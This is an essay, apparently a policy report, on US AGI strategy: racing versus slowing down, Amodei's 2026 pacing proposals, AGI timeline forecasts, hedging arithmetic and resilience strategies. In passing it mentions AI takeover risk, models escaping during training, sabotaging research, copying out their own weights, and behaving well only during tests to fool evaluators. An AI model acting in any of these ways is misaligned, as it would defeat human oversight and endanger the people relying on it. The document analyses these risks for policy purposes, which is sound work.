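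A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down, and a process expected to widen the lead could also make it dangerous. In May 2026 Anthropic expected the American lead to grow, partly because AI models would increasingly help build their successors. Four months later Amodei gave this process, known as recursive self-improvement, as his first reason for slowing down, because it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

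### Slowing down

A slowdown has the opposite problem, because it gives researchers time to make AI controllable but may let a rival that keeps going catch up. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and he compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. He believes even an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk, because current models show many of the problems researchers need to solve.

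In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026, the group behind *AI 2027* gives four ways for the US government to slow its own companies:

- require a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- make companies spend most of their computing power on serving customers and some of it on published safety research, with suggested minimums of 70 and 25 percent;
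- let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors decide whether each company is below it.

Each option has weaknesses. A pause is simple to enforce, but companies could stockpile training data for when it ends. Fixed shares of computing power would gain most of the extra time early on, when AI is weaker and time is less valuable. The nine-month rule is better timed, since it slows progress most when AI is improving fastest. The AI Futures Project prefers risk limits in theory, but companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

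The group also gives an illustration in which the chance of an irreversible AI takeover might be 75 percent if companies went at full speed. Risk limits might lower it to about 40 percent without the United States losing its lead. Suppose an official accepts this 35-point reduction but doubts that the lead would survive, and thinks a world dominated by China would be half as bad as an AI takeover. Slowing down would then be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of Chinese dominance by more than 70 points. If another official had the same view of China but thought slowing down would only reduce the chance of takeover from 4 to 2 percent, a 4-point increase in the chance of Chinese dominance would cancel the benefit. People who agree about China can therefore reach opposite conclusions about slowing down because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

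The size of the lead limits how long a country can slow down alone. In May, Anthropic estimated the American lead to be "at least several months". The slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants would last longer than that, and could use up even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped to secure. But China would probably slow down too. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less valuable secrets to steal. How much China would slow down depends on how much its progress relies on copying, which is also among the most disputed questions in the debate over export controls.

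A slowdown on both sides would be better but is difficult to arrange. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. Incentives may be another obstacle. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. In this game, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the outcome worse.

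Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model once both countries face a growing shared risk, such as misalignment. Another RAND report on the race similarly concludes that the incentives will favour speed until the countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. Common knowledge means that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Private worry in Washington and Beijing would not be enough. Both models are simplifications, and their results depend on assumed payoffs.

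### The case for racing

The argument for racing usually relies on three premises:

1. A lead in AI lasts, so the first country to reach AGI keeps an advantage.
2. Going faster adds little to the risk of losing control.
3. If the risk proves greater than expected, the leader can still slow down.

Racing can make sense if speed adds almost no risk, or if it adds risk but the leader can reliably stop in time. But if speed is dangerous and the leader can't stop, even a lasting lead may be worthless.

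The best argument that a lead would last is that it compounds. More computing power lets a company run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which make further experiments more productive. Rivals can copy the leader's advances, however. James Fearon adds, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that even a huge lead would not let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could not rehearse disabling all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, and the defender could use decoys or take its systems off the network. Supporters of racing can rightly answer that a lead that didn't allow conquest would still bring wealth and influence. But if an American lead would be brief or of limited military use, a Chinese one might be too, and coming second would then be less of a disaster. Anyone who fears a permanent Chinese lead but expects an American one to fade has to explain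 why the two would differ.

Few people defend the second premise directly. Kreps argues that a fast race could be safer, but she is concerned with states misjudging each other, not with their losing control of their AI systems. A more common defence is that it's safer for American companies to be ahead because they are more careful than Chinese ones. American companies also have a selfish reason to be careful, since courts might hold them liable for a damaging cyberattack. These are good arguments about who should lead, but they don't show that the leader should go as fast as it can. The corner-cutting Brundage describes and the Hugging Face incident suggest that careful companies also make mistakes under pressure.

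The AI Futures Project believes the US government could order its companies to slow down today with essentially no preparation. If the government plans to slow down later, however, it will have difficulty knowing when. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and that losing control of a system more powerful than its makers would be irreversible. By the time the government decides to act, the race might also be harder to stop. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that expectations of an overwhelming first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race that endangers the United States. An American decision to stop would not automatically reassure a rival that had spent years trying to catch up. The most convincing response to these problems is to set up and test ways of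 slowing development before the race starts.

### How the Two Moonshots players chose

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, the simulated crisis described earlier, shows how much these premises can influence a decision. Predd and colleagues report that players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Players were also divided between those who put safety first and those who feared China more.

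The players also disagreed about how much time the government had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Someone who thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon will accept measures that would seem reckless to someone who expects a long period of gradual adoption.

Several of the ideas for speeding up American companies, such as more investment and looser energy rules, could be useful whatever happens with AGI. Another idea is to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data, which might help in a race but would also expose the data to any misaligned model.

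Players had to judge how soon China would succeed and whether the American company had really built AGI, without being able to check these technical claims. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, which makes sense given how many of their recommendations depended on the answer. Six discussions cannot prove that the players' beliefs caused their choices. Some may have adopted whichever belief suited the policy they already preferred.

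### A crash programme with brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse does not say whether the United States should centralise AGI development. She asks how to limit the damage if it does. Her seven safety features draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and nobody has tried them in such a project:

- rules for reporting danger, with protected channels for staff;
- pause protocols;
- a board with legal power to block the next step;
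- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the risk;
- a division that follows rivals' progress and prepares for diplomacy;
- research on how to verify international agreements;
- limits on how much of the project's own research AI may carry out.

Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model's training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, to give leaders some warning. Before each new stage, the project would have to present a safety case, a reasoned argument that it was safe to continue, which the board could reject. The burden of proof would therefore fall on those who wanted to continue the project, rather than on those who wanted to stop it, as is usual.

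Urgent warnings would need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 for news of imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a dissent channel that must resolve a complaint rather than just record it, and that lets a stand-in argue the case so the person who complained can stay anonymous.

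These features would make a crash programme less dangerous if AI were hard to control. They would also slow it somewhat, and each auditor would be another person who could leak secrets. The pressure to override them would be greatest when they mattered most. If intelligence agencies reported that China was a month behind, a board that blocked the next training run would be defying the project's purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises this, and wants leaders to accept from the start that racing might not be the way to keep the country safe.

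China's reaction is harder to fix. Beijing would see a large American programme to reach AGI first, and would have little reason to trust brakes it could not inspect. Research on verification might eventually help, but the programme would provoke Beijing as soon as the president announced it.

### The pacing dispute of September 2026

Since September 2026, American politicians and AI companies have argued in public about whether to slow down. On 12 September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm that they had. He was not asking for a halt to training. His main reasons were recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. This was a forecast from someone with a commercial interest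 in how people see his industry, but few people are better placed to know what the models can do.

He proposed three steps. AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

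Most of the Anthropic CEO's main rivals agreed, at least in principle, with his call for the AI industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), that no amount of competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. Musk heavily qualified his support, saying in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would reduce misuse but do little about a model that escaped during training or sabotaged the company's own research.

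President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (WVIA, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026), wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and called the danger a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted that AI should be safer, but said that companies should take the lead on safety and that the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate. Evidence that America could slow down without losing its lead might persuade someone with Johnson's worries, but it would be irrelevant to anyone who thinks there is no danger.

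David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending" they needed permission. He has a point about the steps a company can take alone, and Anthropic did take one of them. But a company that slows down by itself may lose its place to a competitor. According to a Fudan University analysis, Anthropic argued in an earlier report that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one, and that a meaningful slowdown would have to include leading laboratories in several countries. Amodei also says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

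Sacks also suspected "regulatory capture", in which established companies obtain rules that hold back newer competitors. Critics who want regulation doubted Amodei's motives too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. These objections suggest that governments should check Amodei's claims with their own experts, and that someone other than the companies should set the pace, but they don't show that he is wrong about the risk.

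China's response was hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The charge had some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop its companies from copying American models, so that a slowdown would not let Beijing overtake the United States. Washington may see these measures as what makes a slowdown feasible, but Beijing can see the whole package as an attempt to lock in the American lead. Controls that protect a country during a unilateral slowdown may therefore make a joint slowdown harder to achieve.

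Amodei kept both parts of his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. He still wants talks with China alongside export controls, and he proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then, outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic.

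Some people who worry about misalignment think this is far too little. The blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to build superintelligence while promoting good safety practices, Anthropic encourages others to do both. If those practices are inadequate, as he believes, this is a bad trade. Zvi rejects Amodei's middle course because he thinks the danger is too great for it, while Trump rejects it because he sees hardly any danger.

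### Which measures survive both futures

A measure survives both futures if, in each, it helps or at worst wastes the resources spent on it. It survives with conditions if it would do harm in one future unless planners add a verifiable safeguard. It is a bet if serious harm remains even with safeguards. Based on the arguments above, the measures sort roughly as follows.

| Measure | Verdict | Condition or remaining danger |
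|---|---|---|
| Government experts who test AI | Survives both | – |
| Research on alignment | Survives both | – |
| Technology to verify agreements | Survives both | – |
| AI in defence and intelligence | Survives with conditions | People approve dangerous actions, and new systems stay isolated until tested |
| Export controls | Survives with conditions | The leader spends part of its lead on safety |
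| Secrecy | Survives with conditions | It covers technical methods but not safety problems |
| Short domestic slowdown | Survives with conditions | The lead is long enough, or China slows down too |
| Crash programme | Bet | It may provoke a race, whatever its internal rules |
| Long halt by one country | Bet | A rival may overtake |

The measures that help in both futures also have weaknesses. A model that behaves well only during tests could fool the government's experts. Much alignment research also makes AI more capable, which is why the AI Futures Project would rather have companies publish their safety work than ask regulators to distinguish alignment research from capabilities research. Both problems call for care, but neither gives officials much reason to delay the work. Beall, who calls for faster military adoption and tighter export controls, also wants alignment research on the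 scale of the Manhattan Project. He describes two races, one against China and one to keep superintelligence under control, and warns that confusing them risks catastrophe.

The conditions are easier to write than to enforce. For example, a government can tighten export controls this year and promise to use the resulting lead for safety later, but the pressure to use it for something else will then be strong. The promise would be more convincing if the government adopted the slowdown rules together with the controls and stated the size of lead at which the rules take effect.

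A bet can still be worth making for a government. In the earlier payoff table, a crash programme was the best choice under rivalry, and an official who is confident that AI is easy to control and that China is close behind could reasonably favour one. But they should state both beliefs openly, so that others can challenge them and revisit the decision if the evidence changes.

### Protecting model weights

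Protecting model weights is a hard case because it seems at first to be good in every future. Strong security makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and for the model to copy out its own weights. A slowdown also depends on security, since a country that stops to study its best model gains little if a competitor steals the model and carries on.

Security measures that protect model weights from thieves tend to keep out other people too, and can lead to secrecy that is dangerous if AI is misaligned. A laboratory that admits only cleared employees excludes the academics, journalists and independent testers who might find that its model is deceiving people. If companies need government help to resist foreign spies, as RAND suggests, officials may also impose classification rules, and employees who spoke publicly about a safety problem might then be breaking the law.

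Outsiders can question a model, read its test results or watch how the company trains it without being able to copy the weights. Some research requires looking inside the model, but outsiders could do it on the company's premises, using machines that data can't leave. Amodei's embedded evaluators would work roughly like this. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and they would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models.

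Each additional person inside the building is a small security risk, and a foreign intelligence service would certainly try to recruit one, so evaluators should be carefully vetted and few in number. Excluding them entirely would be a mistake, because security staff already watch for model theft, but people whose jobs depend on the model's success might all fail to notice that it is misaligned.

The evaluators' independence matters as much as their access. They should be able to report a serious problem to someone outside the company, such as a government agency with cleared staff, even if the details have to stay secret. If the company chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them, outsiders will have good reason to doubt their reports.

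## Hedging against an early arrival of AGI

Whether to race, slow down or do neither depends partly on how soon AGI will arrive. Recent forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Officials who find the later dates more convincing may still have reason to spend on AGI now, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The value of a hedge depends on the chance of an early arrival and the damage it would do, and the most likely date may be a poor guide to either.

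### How far apart the forecasts are

The earliest dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by the group behind *AI 2027*. It forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His colleague Shane Legg has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent, according to Inc. Russia, which does not give his definition of AGI.

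The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts and superforecasters, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives the latest dates. Sentinel, another forecasting group, gives dates in between.

| Forecaster | When | What has to exist | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
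| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | – |
| Sentinel | Earlier in 2026 | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2028 to 2050, median 2039 | No slowdown or catastrophe |
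| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

Definitions can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. But definitions don't explain the whole spread in the table. Sentinel's definition of superintelligence is stricter than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, yet Sentinel's median forecast is 8 to 11 years earlier. Part of this gap may arise because the Institute also requires the system to be on sale, to cost no more than five times as much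 as human labour, and to be recognised as AGI by most of the panel.

The survey also came before the main evidence for the November forecast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR investigated the company for 11 weeks and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation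 implies superintelligence within a year.

This evidence is important but hard to check. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The evidence also covers only one company. Several simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they draw on overlapping data. One relies on employees' estimates of their own productivity, which may be too high.

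Individual forecasters also change their minds quickly. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his AGI estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he and his colleagues expected a superhuman researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and two to three years away in October 2026.

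Most recent errors in AI forecasts have been underestimates of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were also often too slow. He adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. These results give planners who rely on the later medians a reason to take an early arrival more seriously than those medians suggest, although 18 months of fast progress do not show that AGI is close.

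### When a hedge pays for itself

Suppose a hedge costs $2 billion and would avert a loss of $100 billion if AGI arrived early. The chance of early arrival at which it breaks even is:

break-even chance = cost ÷ loss averted = 2 ÷ 100 = 2 percent

A planner who sees a 5 percent chance that AGI will arrive early would expect to save $5 billion by spending $2 billion.

Even experts who expect AGI late see a fair chance that it comes sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Officials hedging against arrival by 2030 need a separate estimate for that date, because experts who agree about 2039 can still disagree sharply about 2030.

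The break-even chance depends on how much damage the hedge would avert, which may be much smaller than the total damage AGI could do. If early AGI would cause $100 billion of damage and a team of government evaluators would prevent a tenth of it, the break-even chance rises from 2 percent to 20 percent.

Side effects also change the threshold. If cyber defences cost $2 billion but bring $1.5 billion in benefits whenever AGI arrives, only $0.5 billion is at risk and the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. A licensing system for AI companies might also cost $2 billion but suppress $3 billion worth of useful research if AGI came late. Its threshold would be nearly 5 percent, even if it averted the full $100 billion loss if AGI came early.

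Hedges against the same loss also overlap, so each additional one averts less damage. Suppose early arrival would cause $100 billion in damage and each $2 billion measure halves whatever remains. The first measure averts $50 billion and the second $25 billion, so the first four are worth buying only if the chance of early arrival exceeds 4, 8, 16 and 32 percent respectively. An official who puts that chance at 10 percent should therefore buy only the first two. These diminishing returns partly answer the complaint that the threat of catastrophe can justify any amount of precaution. They don't help if officials treat the possible loss as unlimited, because then any chance justifies any cost. Those officials would have to set a budget first and ask which hedges reduce the danger most for the money.

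### Hedges that take too long

A hedge that takes four years to build gives no protection if AGI arrives in two. Planners therefore need to estimate the chance that AGI arrives after the hedge is ready but before the country would have had the same protection anyway.

Two hypothetical hedges each cost $2 billion. The quick one takes one year and would avert $40 billion of damage. The slow one takes four years and would avert $100 billion. Without either hedge, the government would have the same protection after six years through its normal programmes. The table shows how much three officials with different beliefs would expect each hedge to save, before subtracting its cost.

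| The official thinks AGI will come | Chance in year 1 | Chance in years 2–4 | Chance in years 5–6 | Saving from quick hedge | Saving from slow hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very soon | 20% | 50% | 10% | $24 billion | $10 billion |
| Possibly soon | 2% | 12% | 6% | $7.2 billion | $6 billion |
| Probably late | 0% | 1% | 3% | $1.6 billion | $3 billion |

The official who expects AGI very soon gains much more from the quick hedge than from the slow one, although the quick hedge prevents less than half as much damage. The official who expects it late should buy only the slow hedge, because the quick one would save less than it costs. So starting slow projects now can be sensible for someone with long timelines, but someone who wants protection within two years should ignore them.

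If AGI is as likely to arrive in year five as in year six, starting the slow hedge a year late halves its expected saving. For the official in the middle row, the saving falls from $6 billion to $3 billion.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, only measures that take months will be ready in time. A government could hire outside specialists on short contracts, borrow testers from its national laboratories and rehearse who would make decisions in a crisis, but it would not have time to train a new generation of AI experts. Some slow projects have a quick version, such as renting secure computing space while a permanent centre is built. Planners who worry about both early and late arrival could pay for the quick version and the slow one.

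Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are correct. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and prioritize the measures they can carry out quickly. This is good advice for quick measures. But a four-year project started today would still finish too late if AGI arrived in two years, so the reason to start it now is that AGI may take five or six.

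### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues devote a chapter to decisions that officials have to make before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the report, and the companies that make these models have a large stake in how governments respond to AGI. However, the human authors saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction.

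The chapter starts from the premise that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and the government is unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and the failure will be obvious to everyone. If the government prepares and AI does not arrive until 2050, it will still have gained skilled staff and better ways of testing AI.

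Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing case. Rules bring compliance costs and lost research, and badly designed ones can also concentrate power by discouraging open-source development and prevent people from using today's AI for defence. Officials may overlook these costs because they are spread over many people and years. The argument about unequal costs is therefore more convincing for hiring evaluators than for restricting what companies may do.

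They propose sorting policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI, ways of tracking its progress and forums for international coordination are supposed to be worthwhile whether AI transforms the world in 2030 or 2050, and even if it does so through a completely different technology. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or waiting to see how AI affects jobs if it is further away. These policies should openly state the date they assume and include a way to reconsider them.

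The earliest date in that test is 2030, which now looks too late. A new international forum might be useful in 2030 but barely exist in 2027. Sarma and colleagues include a caveat about lead time but still describe the whole group as a priority regardless of when people expect AGI. Adding a 2027 scenario would distinguish expertise that a government can hire quickly from institutions that take years to build.

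They also match the assumed date to the type of policy:

- Security and safety measures should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared costs much more than building evaluation capacity too soon.
- Support for research, infrastructure and talent should continue whatever the forecasts show, because these investments take years to pay off.
- Help for workers can respond to visible effects such as job losses, but governments have to build the means of providing it beforehand.

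Support for displaced workers can be urgent even when it seems able to wait. Extra unemployment insurance and retraining take years of legislative and administrative work to set up, so a government that waits for mass redundancies before starting will be too late. If AI automated many kinds of office work at once, there might also be few comparable jobs to retrain for.

The advice on research is more doubtful. Sarma and colleagues treat support for American AI research as useful whenever AGI arrives, which assumes that faster American progress is good in every scenario. If AGI is close and hard to control, some of that support could bring the danger sooner. Support for safety research and better tests carries less of this risk.

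### Hedges that are hard to undo

Officials who buy a hedge and then learn that AGI is far away will want to stop paying for it. Suppose a hedge costs $2 billion a year and would avert a $100 billion loss if AGI arrived within two years, and that after two years it becomes clear whether AGI is close. If the government can cancel then, it risks $4 billion and breaks even at a 4 percent chance of early arrival. If it has to commit to ten years from the start, it risks $20 billion and breaks even at a 20 percent chance.

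Emergency powers over AI companies are much harder to end than a short contract, because the officials who hold them may be reluctant to give them up. A later government could also use those powers against its opponents. A national AGI project would also be hard to end, because it would acquire contractors, staff and political supporters whose jobs depend on it.

Combining reversibility with lead time gives a rough guide to which hedges to buy.

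| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Quick to set up | Short contracts for outside experts and rehearsed plans. Worth buying even if early arrival is unlikely. | Emergency powers. Draft them in advance, but activate them only in a crisis and with an expiry date. |
| Slow to set up | A new evaluation centre or a larger retraining system. Start now if AGI could plausibly arrive after it is ready. | A national AGI project. A poor hedge against very early arrival, because it may come too late and then be hard to stop. |

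Reversibility is more valuable because forecasts change quickly. A government that had followed Kokotajlo's estimates would have slowed its preparations in late 2025 and sped them up again in 2026. These changes would have been annoying but affordable under short contracts, while the first one alone could have cost tens of billions of dollars if the government had committed to a national project.

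Flexibility has drawbacks too. Sarma and colleagues warn that starting and stopping research, training and construction with every new forecast is expensive and may let steadier competitors get ahead. The best specialists may also refuse to leave a secure job for a one-year contract. A government could address this by hiring a small permanent team and adding temporary staff when the danger seems greater.

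Doing nothing can also have irreversible consequences. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model weights. No later security programme could undo the theft. So an official who prefers reversible policies should not automatically prefer delay, especially when it leaves something valuable unprotected.

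### Planning on the worst case

Chorev and Predd argue that national-security leaders, whether bullish or bearish about AI, have to be ready for an AI crisis this decade because events may force one on them. They expect some measures that seem unnecessary or infeasible today to look obvious in hindsight. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

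Many emergency measures would also help in milder scenarios. A plan for a sudden AI-driven cyberattack, for example, would help with a gradual increase in attacks. But early and late arrivals of AGI also call for different preparations. A government preparing for AGI in 2027 would have good reason to neglect university courses and retraining, which would be among its most useful investments if AGI came in 2045. The worst case is therefore a poor basis for the whole budget.

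Many early-arrival hedges will bring little return if the later forecasts are right. Supporters can defend them as insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house never burned down, but insurers know how often houses burn and nobody has a record of AGI arrivals. The case is stronger for hedges that are useful anyway. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), both experts and superforecasters put the chance that AI will cause a major harmful event by 2050 at more than half. If they are right, defences built for an early AGI could well be useful even if it does not arrive early.

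False alarms may do more lasting damage than wasted money. If a defence minister tells the legislature that AGI will arrive in 2027 and it doesn't, the next minister may struggle to get money in 2030, when the danger could be greater. Legislators already have some reason to be sceptical. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts or from past failed ones. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. His motive is understandable, but listeners can no longer tell how much of the urgency reflects his forecast.

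Ministers can protect their credibility by giving probabilities and explaining what would change them. If they gave a 20 percent chance of AGI in 2027 and it did not arrive that year, their estimate would not be refuted, although newspapers might report it that way. The AI Futures Project follows a version of this practice. In August, its forecaster Brendan Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, after lowering his model's figures because they seemed too confident. The group's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments respond to a warning by doing so, and AGI does not arrive when forecast, that would not show that the warning was wrong.

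Concentrating on an early arrival can also draw attention away from slower dangers, such as gradual job losses or the misuse of existing models. More money would not fully solve this problem, because a government has few people who understand AI. The best response is to reserve some staff and funding for slower dangers in advance, since almost any long-term project looks less urgent than a crisis that might happen next year. This would leave fewer people to prepare for an early AGI, but officials should accept that unless they are nearly certain that AGI is close.

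The most worrying objection is that the forecasts may help cause the race they predict. Sarma and colleagues explain that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI, which may speed up its development. They cite Moore's Law, the observation that chips improve at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a shared target, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. If Washington published a strategy based on AGI arriving in 2027, Beijing might conclude that it had to hurry too.

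Forecasts that AGI will arrive early can also slow the race to build it. Lifland and colleagues use theirs to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they believe companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher. Shared expectations can help governments and companies coordinate safety research. Whether a forecast speeds up the race therefore depends largely on how governments respond. Better cyber defences, government evaluators and rehearsed emergency plans would give a rival much less reason to accelerate than a crash programme would.

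## Strategies meant to hold in every future

A government can add hedges to almost any plan, but some authors propose a complete strategy meant to work however AI develops. If such a strategy worked, officials would not have to choose among Mazarr and Agachi's six archetypal strategies, decide whether racing is justified, or predict which of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds will occur.

Most proposals rely on resilience, the ability to keep working through damage and recover from it. The main alternative is for states to threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to use AI to dominate the others.

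### Riding out the arrival of AGI

Frelinger and Mueller of RAND call their strategy AGI Rideout. Under it, the United States would make its AI ecosystem (companies, researchers, data centres, chip factories and power supplies) harder to disable and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. It would not try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route the technology takes, and to leave later leaders as many options as possible.

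An earlier chapter by Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives an idea of what the first part might involve. A country could intercept attacks, duplicate important facilities at home and in allied countries, and prepare to rebuild quickly. Hardening depends on the target. A data centre may need protection from missiles, software from hackers, and researchers from assassins or bribes.

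Mueller finds such measures attractive because most give a country little new power to attack. They also work even if the rival does not believe American threats or promises. A backup data centre carries some risk, though, because its owner could use it to train a larger model. Governments and companies have to pay for most of these measures in advance, and Mueller expects American companies to resist spending that makes them less efficient. Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed.

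### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. Suppose two hostile countries each keep all their nuclear bombers at a few airfields. Either could destroy the other's bombers in a surprise attack, so in a crisis both have a reason to attack first, even if both would prefer peace. If each country puts missiles on submarines that the other can't find, a surprise attack no longer disarms the victim, and leaders can wait. Nikita Lalwani explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that a first strike against a country with such a "secure second strike" would be suicidal.

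Part of this carries over to AI. A state that fears a rival is about to reach AGI may want to attack the rival's data centres, but it gains less if the rival's AI industry would survive. A state confident that it could withstand a rival's breakthrough also has less reason to panic when it hears of one. This matters because, as Mueller points out, leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, which may be wrong.

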